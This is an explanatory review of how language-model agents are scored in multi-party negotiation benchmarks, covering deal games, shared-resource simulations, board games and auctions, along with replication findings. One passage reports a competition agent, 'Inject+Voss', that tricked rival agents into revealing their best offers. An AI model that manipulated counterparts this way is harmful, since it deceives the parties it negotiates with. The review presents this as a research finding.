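# Scoring language-model agents in multi-party negotiation: what benchmark results show and what they leave out

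## What is a multi-party negotiation benchmark?

A multi-party negotiation benchmark is a standardised test in which three or more AI agents bargain with one another and a program scores the result, whether or not they reach a deal. Each agent represents a party with its own interests, such as a port developer, a fishing crew or a country in a board game. The researchers who build the test write the rules and decide beforehand how many points each outcome is worth to each party. Some tests have the agents draft an agreement with several clauses, others have them share a stock of fish that can run out, and others are games in which a player needs allies to win.

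### Agents, runs and payoffs

The player in a multi-party negotiation benchmark is an agent, which is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) together with the instructions, memory and code that let it act over many turns. The setup is everything around the model: prompts, memory, message format, rules and number of rounds. Changing the setup can change the score. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of ten strategy board games in which the model Qwen3.8-Max finished ahead of 70.2% of its opponents with one piece of connecting software and 58.3% with another. In single games, the gap ranged from 42 points in favour of one piece of software to 33 points in favour of the other. A score therefore describes an agent in a particular setup, and it is a little careless to print only the model's name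 beside it.

A run starts with private instructions. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiation, one party is told that environmental and noise controls matter most to it, that workforce transition comes second, and that its preferences on the remaining issues are not "worth a war". It also receives a points table and a minimum score. Each round, one party proposes a full deal, with one option per issue. No part of a failed proposal is binding, and the first deal that passes is final. The agent can use a private scratchpad for calculations. At the end, a program looks up each party's payoff from the deal.

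*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes a small game that illustrates the other basic terms. Three representatives, all copies of one model, vote on a plan. If the vote fails, their groups get 41, 42 and 42 points. Each figure is that group's threshold, the lowest payoff at which it should accept a deal, set by what it gets without one. The second representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60. Surplus is payoff above the threshold, so this plan offered surpluses of 10, 16 and 18, or 44 in all. It was also a Pareto improvement on no deal, meaning that it would have made at least one group better off and none worse off. But only the first representative could put a plan on the ballot, and it chose one that paid 77, 33 and 71. The second representative, whose group would have lost nine points, voted no. The rules required unanimity, so the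 plan failed and each group got only its no-deal payoff.

All three wanted a deal, but each wanted a different one, which makes this a mixed-motive game. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test suite for models that also handle images, separates such games from cooperative ones, in which all players share one objective, and from competitive ones, in which one player's gain is another's loss. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), Tim Davidson and colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne give the everyday example of two friends who order a pizza and agree about the cheese but argue over the slices.

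In self-play, the same agent plays every party, as in Ali's game. In cross-play, different agents negotiate with each other, for instance one built on an Anthropic model and one built on an OpenAI model.

### Why use a game at all?

A list of questions with fixed answers is cheaper to run and easier to mark than a negotiation, but it becomes less useful over time. Models reach the top of the scale, the answers get into training data, or the questions stop separating one system from the next, according to *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a continuously running games arena at Google DeepMind and Kaggle. The EPFL group made much the same complaint two years earlier and added that one-shot questions are a poor match for how people now use models, which is to act over many turns and increasingly with other models.

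A negotiation has no answer key of that kind. Whether an offer is good depends on what the other parties want, which they keep to themselves, and on what they will do next. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built on business-school cases, adds that stronger counterparts make the test harder, so its difficulty rises as the models negotiating with each other improve.

Much of the difficulty in these benchmarks comes from hidden preferences, because an agent must first work out from the others' requests and refusals what they would accept. When every party's points are visible, finding a good deal is mostly arithmetic, though agents can fail at that too. Ali's proposer saw everybody's payoffs but put a plan that helped all three groups to the vote in only 6 of 60 games. When the display also showed how many groups each plan would benefit, the figure was 31.

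Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that a game benchmark run only once also becomes outdated, because models, prompts and software change. The EPFL group worried about cost, and about prompts that suit one model better than another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) raises the objection that seems hardest to answer: agents' behaviour depends so heavily on context that a stylised game, however often it is run, may reveal little about how they would act in real use.

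### What changes with a third party

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies the two-party case, in which a buyer and a seller each have a secret price limit. If the seller will take no less than 60 and the buyer will pay no more than 100, a deal creates 40 points of surplus, and the price only determines how they split it. Either side can walk away without a deal.

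With three parties, two can agree and leave the third out. Among *n* parties, there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 2 coalitions (groups of at least two) that exclude somebody. That gives 0 coalitions for two parties, 3 for three and 56 for six.

Whether a coalition can impose its deal depends on the voting rule. In an earlier set of games, Ali had copies of GPT-4.1 play 12 conflicts of interest, twice under majority rule and twice under unanimity. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and in all 15 at least one group lost points. Under unanimity, which gives each party a veto, two passed, and everyone gained from both. The sample is small and one model played every party, so the exact proportions are weak evidence. The direction of the difference is less surprising, because a party can block a loss only if the others need its vote. A veto can also keep everyone at the fallback, as it did in the 77–33–71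 game.

Side agreements add a further complication, whether or not they are binding. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds games from the position papers of a climate negotiation exercise. At each turn, one pair of players can agree on commitments that nobody can later undo, so each deal changes what is left for everyone else to negotiate. In the conquest game of *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), players talk in private and their promises aren't binding, so alliances form and break as interests shift.

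There is also free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's restraint without practising any. Suppose giving up one unit today returns two units to the group tomorrow, shared equally. With two parties, the one that gives gets its unit back, but with five it gets back only 0.4 and the other four share the remaining 1.6. The group still gains from each sacrifice, but a party that cares only about its own payoff now has a reason to leave the sacrifice to others. A strike has the same structure, because if enough workers walk out, wages rise for all workers, including those who stayed at work and kept getting paid.

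### From the classroom to language models

The scoring in these benchmarks came from negotiation teachers. The game theorist Howard Raiffa explored many ways of scoring negotiation outcomes in a 1982 book, according to *The Value of Using Scorable Simulations in Negotiation Training*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Susskind's *Scorable Games* (1985) described Harborco, a role-play in which six parties negotiate over a deepwater port. Of its possible agreements, 55 meet the minimum conditions for approval, and only 9 of those satisfy all six parties. Teachers run the game with several groups at once and compare the results, which is most of what a benchmark does. Very few groups reach a six-way agreement, according to the course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *HARBORCO*.

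Susskind also cautioned that students want an agreement because they want a high score, whereas people in actual negotiations have a strong motive to do well for themselves. The same concern applies to software agents, whose motives come from a prompt.

Computer scientists had meanwhile built competitions for hand-coded negotiating programs, mostly with two parties. In 2022 Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, by combining a language model with a planning system, but it needed extensive training on human games. A year later, *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted a six-party teaching exercise, with general-purpose language models such as GPT-4 playing the students' roles. In 2024 the EPFL group tested language models in two-party rental negotiations, in both self-play and cross-play.

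### The main families

Other researchers soon moved beyond contracts. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which agents draw on a common resource that regrows unless they take too much. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) made the board game Diplomacy playable for models with no special training. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Concordia contest, which placed agents in simulated social scenes such as a labour dispute. A last group of benchmarks covers markets and shared workplaces, where agents bid for goods or divide up work. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), for example, uses sealed-bid auctions.

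| Family | Example | What the score counts | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals over several issues | Abdelnabi and colleagues, six parties | Runs that end in an acceptable deal | GPT-4, best prompt design: 81% five-way agreement, 33% six-way |
| Shared resources | Piatti and colleagues, GovSim | Runs in which the resource lasts all 12 months | GPT-4o, best of fifteen models: 53.3% |
| Board games with alliances | Duffy and colleagues, Diplomacy | Points for survival, territory and an early win | o3 ahead of Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, 20 games each (p = 0.79) |
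| Simulated social scenarios | Smith and colleagues, Concordia contest | Position between the worst possible result (0) and the best (1) | Mean of 0.426 for agents built on Gemma 2 |
| Markets and shared workplaces | Albayaydh and Zhao, auctions | Auctions with an efficient allocation | 100% for both models tested |

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they aren't comparable across rows. Three of the rows also cover older models, since GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 all date from before 2025. The Diplomacy result is close to a tie, because two equally good players would often show a gap of that size by luck. The perfect score in the auctions doesn't reflect how differently the two models bid. One bid exactly what the item was worth to it in every trial and the other did so in 3.3% of trials, but the allocation was efficient either way.

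### Scoring a party, the group, or the order of finish

An individual score is the payoff or surplus of the agent in one seat. Seats are rarely equal, however. Ali's proposer, for example, had a large advantage because it controlled the ballot. Zhang and colleagues account for this by rotating every agent through the seats. Duffy and colleagues instead always have the model under test play France, against six copies of the same small model.

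A group score measures the combined outcome for all parties. Benac and colleagues take each player's final payoff, subtract what that player would have got with no negotiation, and add up the results. This sum treats a point as worth the same to every party, and it doesn't show who got the points. Piatti and colleagues report several measures side by side because, they argue, no single number can track the state of a game like theirs.

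A relative score is based only on the order in which agents finish, not on their points. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent *i* a strength γᵢ such that the chance of *i* beating *j* is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Zhang and colleagues apply this method to three-player games by splitting each finishing order into pairs. They centre the ratings at 1500 within each population of players, so a 1600 from one tournament cannot be compared with a 1600 from another. Smith and colleagues ranked their entrants by Elo because random variation between scenarios made the raw scores hard to compare. However, a ranking does not show how well the winner negotiated, since some agent comes first even in a contest whose entrants averaged 0.426.

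The three kinds of score can give conflicting assessments of a single deal. In Ali's game, the proposer's own surplus would have been 36 points under the plan it offered, 10 under the plan its colleague requested, and 16 under a further available compromise, which paid the three parties 57, 47 and 50. The group's total surpluses are 56, 44 and 29, in the same order, so the total is also highest under the plan that leaves one party nine points worse off. When the three parties are ranked by payoff, the proposer comes first under its own plan and under the compromise. It comes last under the requested plan, with 51 points against 58 and 60, and also when the vote fails and it gets 41.

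## How is a deal among several parties turned into a score?

A reader can work out by hand who gains from each of the three plans in Ali's game, but most deal games are too large for that. In the six-party game of Abdelnabi and colleagues, the parties must settle five issues with three to five options each, which gives 720 possible deals (3 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 5). A program sorts these into acceptable and unacceptable deals using a rule that researchers give it, and the score depends heavily on that rule.

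### The six-party game

One party wants to build and run a large project, such as an airport. Another supplies the budget and holds a veto. The other four include those that would benefit but want better terms, those that want to restrict the project, such as environmentalists, and those whose business or living conditions it would disturb.

Each party has a private table that assigns points to every option on every issue. Party *i*'s payoff from a deal π, written Sᵢ(π), is the sum of its points for the five options in the deal, and it cannot exceed 100. If a party doesn't care about an issue, all the options on that issue are worth zero points to it. Because the parties care about different issues, a party can concede on an issue that matters little to it in return for a concession on one that matters more. Each party also has a private threshold, written τᵢ.

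A deal passes if it meets the thresholds of at least five of the six parties, including the project's proposer and the budget holder. In the basic version of the game, 55 of the 720 possible deals pass and 12 satisfy all six parties, according to Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, a replication from the University of Amsterdam. A deal picked at random would therefore pass about 8% of the time and satisfy all six parties less than 2% of the time.

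The proposer opens with its preferred deal. One agent then speaks in each of 24 rounds, so each agent gets four turns. On its turn, an agent receives its instructions, its points table and the last six public messages. It calculates in a private scratchpad, then writes a public message that either supports an earlier deal or suggests a new one. It also writes a private plan, which it gets back at its next turn. After the last round, the proposer names a final deal.

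A program scores that deal without a vote by looking it up in the six points tables. If the deal passes, each party gets its points. If it fails, each party gets its fallback, normally its threshold. The program applies the budget holder's veto automatically. This makes scoring easy and exact, but it leaves out people's mistakes about which deals to accept or refuse, which matter in real talks. It also makes the main result depend on one proposal by one agent, which the other five can affect only through what they said earlier (another replication has since tried the game with a single agent).

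### The measures

In the formulas below, party 1 is the proposer, party 2 is the budget holder and π* is the final deal.

| Measure | Formula or condition | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Six-way agreement | Sᵢ(π*) ≥ τᵢ for all six parties | Runs |
| Five-way agreement | S₁(π*) ≥ τ₁, S₂(π*) ≥ τ₂, and at most one party has Sᵢ(π*) < τᵢ | Runs |
| Any agreement | At some point the proposer suggests a deal that meets the five-way condition | Runs |
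| Wrong deals | Sᵢ(π) < τᵢ, where *i* is the party that suggested π | Suggested deals |
| Leakage | The message reveals the sender's scores or threshold | Public messages |

Five-way agreement includes deals that all six parties accept. Abdelnabi and colleagues also track the average payoff of each suggested deal, (1/6) Σⱼ Sⱼ(π). An agent cannot see this average because it knows only its own payoff table. If the average rises over a run while the proposer's own payoff falls, the proposer is probably learning what the others want and adjusting its proposals to accommodate them.

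In the replication, GPT-4o mini ended with a five-way agreement in 55% of runs but suggested an acceptable deal at some point in 90%. In about a third of its runs, the proposer found a deal that would have passed and later moved away from it. Wrong deals, which fall below the suggesting agent's own threshold, are a simpler failure because an agent needs only its own score table to avoid them. In the original tests, GPT-3.5 suggested them roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time, whereas GPT-4 rarely did when its prompt guided it through the calculation.

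Other changes to the prompt also made a large difference to GPT-4's results. The best prompt, with 81% five-way agreement, told each agent to infer the others' preferences. Without that instruction, agreement was 60%. When the researchers instead added a step in which agents calculated their scores for earlier deals, it fell to 45%, though the step sounds helpful. These models are old, but swings this large are a reason to ask how many prompts a team tried before reporting a score.

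### What the replication found

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran the basic game 20 times on each of fourteen models, most of them open, and found several errors in the original code, one of which affected leakage. An agent had to put its public message between special markers. If it left out a marker, the program published the whole reply, including the private notes, and GPT-4, which acted as judge, could then record a leak. Most of the leaks in the replication's runs happened this way.

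The group wrote a more forgiving program and a new test for leaks, which searches public messages for the labels of the private sections. On this test, Qwen2.5-72B leaked nothing, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B had a leakage rate of 69%. Even the new test seems to measure whether a model follows a format more than whether it keeps a secret.

Two other errors inflated the agreement rates. The scoring program lowered the proposer's threshold by 10 points in every game, although the prompts offered 10 points only as a bonus for a unanimous deal. And if the proposer's final message contained no readable deal, the program scored an earlier deal instead. The group doesn't think the errors overturn the original results. The errors matter more for weaker models, which break the format more often.

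Twenty games is also a small sample. If a model succeeds in 16 of them, its score is 80%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. (The original study also reports 20 runs per experiment, though 81% isn't a possible result from exactly 20 games, so the number must have varied a little.)

The group's main objection is that the benchmark doesn't support a fair comparison between models, because their ranking changes from game to game. In the basic game, Mistral-Small reached five-way agreement in 80% of runs and Qwen2.5-72B in 85%. Mistral-Small did better in another game, 40% to 30%. In a third, it failed in all 20 runs while Qwen succeeded in 16, a gap too large to be explained by small samples.

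Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also tried sixteen versions of the prompt on two models. GPT-4o mini's five-way rate ranged from 5% to 65%, and Qwen's from 80% to 95%. They argue that choosing a prompt because it suits one model may bias a comparison with another. That worry is reasonable, although in this test Qwen had the higher five-way rate with every prompt. The choice of measure mattered more. On six-way agreement, GPT-4o mini led with eleven prompts and tied with five. Over 320 runs per model, GPT-4o mini satisfied all six parties 27 times and Qwen 5 times, about as often as picking deals at random would. Qwen was much better at finding a deal that five parties could accept, but it nearly always left the sixth below its threshold.

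The five games have similar subjects and points tables. All are about construction projects, as were ten new games that the group generated with the original prompt. When the group removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, the new games covered other subjects, including a military budget and the planning of a conference. Every game has 55 to 57 passing deals, but the number of deals that satisfy all six parties varies more, from 12 to 35, so six-way rates from different games aren't directly comparable.

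A simple program also does surprisingly well. It takes the previous deal and improves it for the party whose turn it is, one randomly chosen issue at a time, until that party reaches its threshold. In the basic game it got 63% five-way and 47% six-way agreement. The six-way figure is higher than GPT-4's 33%, and only two models in the replication did better, with 55% and 65%, both derived from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Those two also reached at least 90% on the five-way measure, which leaves little room to tell stronger models apart. The replicators point out that a fixed rule like this leaves out the bluffing and withholding of information that people use in negotiations, but the scores don't measure these directly either.

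Telling some agents to be greedy or to sabotage the talks has moved agreement rates in opposite directions. When GPT-4 played every party, one greedy environmental party cut five-way agreement from 81% to 57%, and a greedy proposer cut it to 27%. In the replication, GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 55% to 80% with the greedy environmental party, and to 90% when one party was told to sabotage the talks. The replication team suggests that the other agents may make concessions earlier when they face a greedy one. With 20 games per condition, some of this could be luck, but a higher agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agents were more cooperative.

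### Three deals scored six ways

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added three measures that economists use to judge how well a group is doing: the sum of the payoffs, the lowest payoff and the product of the payoffs. In the runs they describe, all three mostly moved together, but they can diverge. Suppose three parties, each with a threshold of 50, have three possible deals, with the proposer's payoff listed first.

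| Measure | 90–55–50 | 65–65–65 | 95–60–45 | Best deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Passes | Passes | Fails | Tie between two |
| All but one must accept | Passes | Passes | Passes | Tie between all three |
| Total payoff | 195 | 195 | 200 | 95–60–45 |
| Worst-off party's payoff | 50 | 65 | 45 | 65–65–65 |
| Product of surpluses | 40 × 5 × 0 = 0 | 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 | 45 × 10 × (−5) = −2,250 | 65–65–65 |
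| Proposer's own payoff | 90 | 65 | 95 | 95–60–45 |

As in Ali's game, the deal with the highest total, here 95–60–45, leaves one party worse off than no deal would. Compared with 90–55–50, it gives the proposer and the second party five more points each and the third party five fewer, so the total rises by five. The product of surpluses, which game theorists associate with John Nash's work on bargaining, is highest for the even split and is zero if any party gains nothing from the deal.

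No measure in the table ranks 90–55–50 alone at the top, but a selfish proposer who needs everyone's consent can be expected to offer it, because it gives the third party just enough to accept. If the deal can pass without one party's vote, the proposer will prefer 95–60–45. Two benchmarks with the same agents and points tables could therefore produce different deals because their voting rules differ.

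Small details of the scoring also change the result. Abdelnabi and colleagues write that a deal must exceed the thresholds, but their code accepts a payoff equal to the threshold. If payoffs must exceed the thresholds, 90–55–50 fails the unanimity test and only 65–65–65 passes. The replication's product measure multiplies whole payoffs instead of surpluses. That gives 247,500 for 90–55–50, 274,625 for 65–65–65 and 256,500 for 95–60–45, so the deal that harms the third party now ranks above 90–55–50, which harms nobody.

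Another weakness of the total is that it depends on the units. Suppose every number in the third party's table, including its threshold, were doubled. Its preferences would be the same, but the totals would be 245, 260 and 245, and the even split would score highest. The product of surpluses would double for every deal, so the ranking would stay the same. The six-party game puts payoffs on a common scale by capping each party at 100 points. This is a sensible convention, but it doesn't establish that ten points matter as much to an airport developer as to the people who live next to the runway.

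### Commitments made one at a time

Benac and colleagues interviewed people who negotiate in humanitarian crises and found that agreements often grow out of a series of smaller deals, rather than one package that everybody accepts or rejects. In their benchmark, one player at a time proposes permanent commitments to a partner of its choice. Each player receives a payoff only at the end, based on how far the group has met various goals and how much that player likes or dislikes each goal. Some goals count in proportion to the commitments made, while others count only once every required commitment is in place.

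This creates a trap that doesn't exist when the parties make only a single final deal. Suppose a joint project is worth 30 points to each of two players. The proposer bundles it with a demand that gives the proposer 10 more points and takes 25 from the partner. The partner would still gain 5, so a player who looks only at the immediate payoff will accept. But the proposer wants the joint project anyway, so the partner could have refused the bundle and got the full 30 later.

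In small games, Benac and colleagues can calculate the exact outcome if every player acts in its own interest. A program finds the best choice on the last turn and works backwards, assuming that every player will choose well on later turns. With ten players and at most two possible commitments each, there are no more than 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of commitments. They then compare each player's actual payoff with its payoff under this exact play and add up the differences, ignoring their signs. This total error measures distance from self-interested play, so it can be large even when the outcome is good. For example, if exact play gives three players 20, 10 and 5 and they actually get 25, 12 and 8, the error is 10 even though every player has done better.

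With five possible commitments per player, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, over a thousand trillion, and the calculation is no longer feasible. For these larger games, the score is the total gain over a baseline in which each player chooses its commitments alone, without negotiation. The score is negative if negotiation left the players worse off in total. An agreement rate can't show such a loss because it can't fall below 0%.

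The climate games are larger still, with 22 players, 45 goals and around 200 rounds. They are based on position papers from a role-play, not from actual governments. A language model, GPT-5.2, extracted the goals and possible actions from the papers and estimated how much each country cared about each goal. When the researchers repeated this conversion five times on the same papers, the lists of actions were very similar (0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical), but the goals were less so (0.79). Since payoffs depend on the goals, part of any score on these games may come from the conversion.

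Benac and colleagues tested planning and learning algorithms, not language-model agents, on these games, and gave every player full knowledge of the others' preferences. On the climate games, a method that assumes others will carry out threats if doing so doesn't lower their own payoff scored 26.6 points above the baseline, with a standard error of 9.8. A method that considers only immediate payoffs scored 18.9 above it. A third, which assumes a player will eventually get everything it wants and so tries only to avoid losses, scored 82.7 below it, though with a standard error of 51.4. This third method did best of the three in games where most goals harmed most players, but it refused too many deals when most goals were beneficial, as in the climate games. So the ranking of methods depends on the type of game here too, even though a program computes every payoff exactly.

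### Do more agreements mean better bargaining?

As Ali's majority votes showed, a group can reach many deals and still leave somebody worse off each time. Agreement rates can also mislead when there are only two parties. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent agreed to pay $900, which a benchmark that counted deals would have recorded as a success.

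The most careful measurements of this problem come from two-party negotiations, where the surplus is easy to define. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TERMS-Bench, in which an agent buys from or sells to a simulated counterpart. (A different team ran the board-game tournament.) A fixed program makes the counterpart's decisions, and a language model only puts them into words. All agents face the same 1,800 situations, so differences in their results don't come from tougher or softer opponents.

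When a profitable deal is possible, the score is the share of the surplus that the agent gets, with zero for no deal. It splits neatly into two parts:

average share of the surplus = deal rate × average share when there is a deal

| Agent | Deal rate | Share when there is a deal | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
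| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Fixed rule: concede 30% each time | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

Of the thirteen models tested, Doubao had the highest deal rate but ranked twelfth on average share, while GLM-5.1 ranked twelfth on deal rate and second on average share. Based on the figures for completed deals, if a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a buyer using Claude Opus 4.6 would pay about $72 and one using Doubao about $79. The fixed rule, which gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer, closed as many deals as Doubao, so a program can reach a deal rate near 100% without understanding anything about its counterpart.

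In a third of the 1,800 cases, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so there is no profitable deal and the agent should walk away. An agent that closed every profitable deal and no others would close deals in only two thirds of cases, so an overall deal rate would make it look worse than an agent that accepted losses to get a deal. Twelve of the thirteen models never accepted such a loss, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so once in 600 cases.

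Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with eleven of the models, using products and price histories from Amazon, and the models ranked in much the same order as before (a rank correlation of 0.90). This partly answers the objection that we can learn little about real trade from a simulated counterpart with made-up prices. The counterpart was still simulated, however, whereas in *PieArena* the models negotiate with one another.

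A negotiator who aims for a larger share risks having the other side walk away. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied this in a competition where 278 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 two-party negotiations over things like a used chair, a rental contract and a job. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so systematic differences in their results come from the prompts rather than the model.

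The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt for warmth and dominance. Warm agents closed more deals and earned more points overall, but earned fewer points in the deals they closed. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but more of their negotiations ended without one. MIT Sloan (2026), announcing the study's publication in *PNAS*, gives the example of an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Its counterparts routinely walked away, so it struggled to gain much for itself. "Therapist 2.0", which was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible, did well both at reaching deals and at gaining value for itself.

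Whether a tough agent outscores a soft one also depends on how many points researchers award when talks fail. In the rental and job negotiations, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points and got 500 if there was no deal. For example, a soft agent might reach a deal in 90% of its negotiations and average 2,000 points per deal, while a tough one reaches a deal in 60% and averages 2,400. With 500 points for a failure, the soft agent averages 1,850 points overall and the tough one 1,640. If a failure were worth 1,500 points because each side had a good alternative, the soft agent would average 1,950 and the tough one 2,040. If researchers left failed talks out of the average, the tough agent would lead by 400 points.

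The competition's results may also depend on its model. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini closed barely half of the possible deals, while every newer model closed at least 95%. Avoiding breakdowns helps a lot when they are common. Payoffs among agents that nearly always agree must differ mostly because of the terms, so warmth might help these agents less than it did in the competition. This is only a guess, since the two tests used different counterparts and nobody has rerun the competition with newer models at the same scale.

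Vaccaro and colleagues ranked entrants on several measures, including their own payoff and how satisfied their counterparts were. One agent, "Inject+Voss", sent messages that tricked its counterparts into revealing their best offers. It was among the best at gaining value for itself, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall rank. Other benchmarks also combine measures, including AgenticPay, which gives buying and selling agents a composite score.

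The headline rates of the six-party game do not measure the share an agent gets when there is a deal. A final deal that gave all six parties exactly their thresholds would count as a complete success, although each party would have done just as well without it.

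## How are agents scored when they share a resource that can run out?

When agents share a resource, what they take this month limits what they can take next month, and one bad month can end the game for everybody. In the deal games, by contrast, failed talks leave every party with its fallback, and the next run starts afresh. A shared-resource game also has no final deal for a program to look up, so the score has to come from the whole series of harvests.

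### The fishing game

The usual starting point is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues built in 2024. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. At the start of each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the program carries out all five decisions at once. The agents then learn what each of them caught and discuss it freely. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. Otherwise the game lasts twelve months. All five agents get the same explanation of these rules, worded to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation.

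The first harvest comes before the first discussion, so a group can empty the lake before anyone has said a word.

The group can safely take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each, because the 50 tons left behind double to 100. If the agents take 12 tons each instead, the first harvest of 60 tons leaves 40, which regrow to 80. The second leaves 20, which regrow to 40. In the third month, the agents try to take 60 tons but get only the remaining 40, which empties the lake. Their total catch is 160 tons, while a group that kept to 10 tons each per month would have caught 600 over the year.

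GovSim has two other versions with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture of 100 hectares, where each sheep eats a hectare of grass a month. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water. The 2024 models did best in the fishing version. Piatti and colleagues suggest this is because a fisherman has to track only one quantity, whereas a shepherd has to relate sheep to grass.

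### Six measures

Most of the scoring depends on how much the group can take without shrinking the stock. Piatti and colleagues call this amount the sustainability threshold. It is unrelated to the thresholds of the deal games, so "sustainable limit" is a safer name here. If h(t) is the stock at the start of month *t* and *g* is the growth factor, which is 2, the limit is

f(t) = the largest *x* for which g × (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)

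The limit is half the stock, which is 50 tons when the lake is full and 10 tons when it holds 20. A group that stays within the limit keeps the lake at its current level, even if that level is low.

In the table, rᵢ(t) is agent *i*'s catch in month *t*. The last column scores the group whose members each took 12 tons, assuming they split the final 40 tons equally.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
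|---|---|---|
| Survival time | m = last month in which h(t) > 5 | 3 months |
| Survival rate | Runs with m = 12, divided by all runs | 0% |
| Gain | Rᵢ = sum of rᵢ(t) over all months | 32 tons per agent |
| Efficiency | 1 − max(0, 12 × f(0) − ΣRᵢ) / (12 × f(0)) | 26.7% |
| Equality | 1 − (sum of gaps between Rᵢ and Rⱼ over all *i* and *j*) / (2 × 5 × ΣRᵢ) | 100% |
| Over-usage, as printed | Number of catches with rᵢ(t) > f(t), divided by 5 × m | 0% |

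Efficiency is the group's total catch as a percentage of the 600 tons that a full lake can supply in a year, capped at 100%. A group that caught 650 tons by emptying the lake in the last month would still score 100%. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With five agents, its minimum is 20%, when one agent catches everything.

The example group is perfectly equal but has no fish left. Piatti and colleagues keep the measures separate because of conflicts like this one, but *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports a single weighted score, in which survival and over-usage count most.

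The printed formula for over-usage looks like a mistake. It compares one agent's catch with the limit for the whole group, which is why the example scores 0% although every agent overfished every month. At most one agent can exceed that limit, half the lake, in a month, so with five agents the result could never exceed 20%, but Piatti and colleagues report values up to 47%. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% for agents built on GPT-4o-mini, which took 20 tons each in the first month. That figure makes sense if the program compares each catch with an equal share of the limit, or 10 tons in a full lake.

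Equal shares don't explain all the 2024 figures either. Claude-3 Haiku's agents used up the stock in the first month with an average equality of 91%. This means at least four of the five agents must typically have taken more than 10 units, yet their reported over-usage is 35.7%. It seems safest to compare over-usage only within a study and to rely more on the other five measures.

### What the models of 2024 did

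Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions, which makes 15 runs per model. These are some of their results:

| Model | Survival rate | Survival time (months) | Gain per agent | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 | 48.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 | 52.0% | 93.6% |
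| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 | 26.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% | 57.3% |

The three best models survived in eight, seven and six of their 15 runs. A 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's survival rate runs from about 30% to 75%, so the order of the top three could easily be luck, but the gap between them and the models at the bottom is too large for that. Claude-3 Haiku, Mistral-7B and both Llama-3 models emptied the resource in the first month of every run. The recurring gain of 20 is the 100 units they took divided among five agents. Those 100 units are also a sixth of the 600 available over a year, which gives the efficiency of 16.7%. Claude-3 Haiku's equality is almost as high as GPT-4o's because its agents took similar shares when they emptied the resource.

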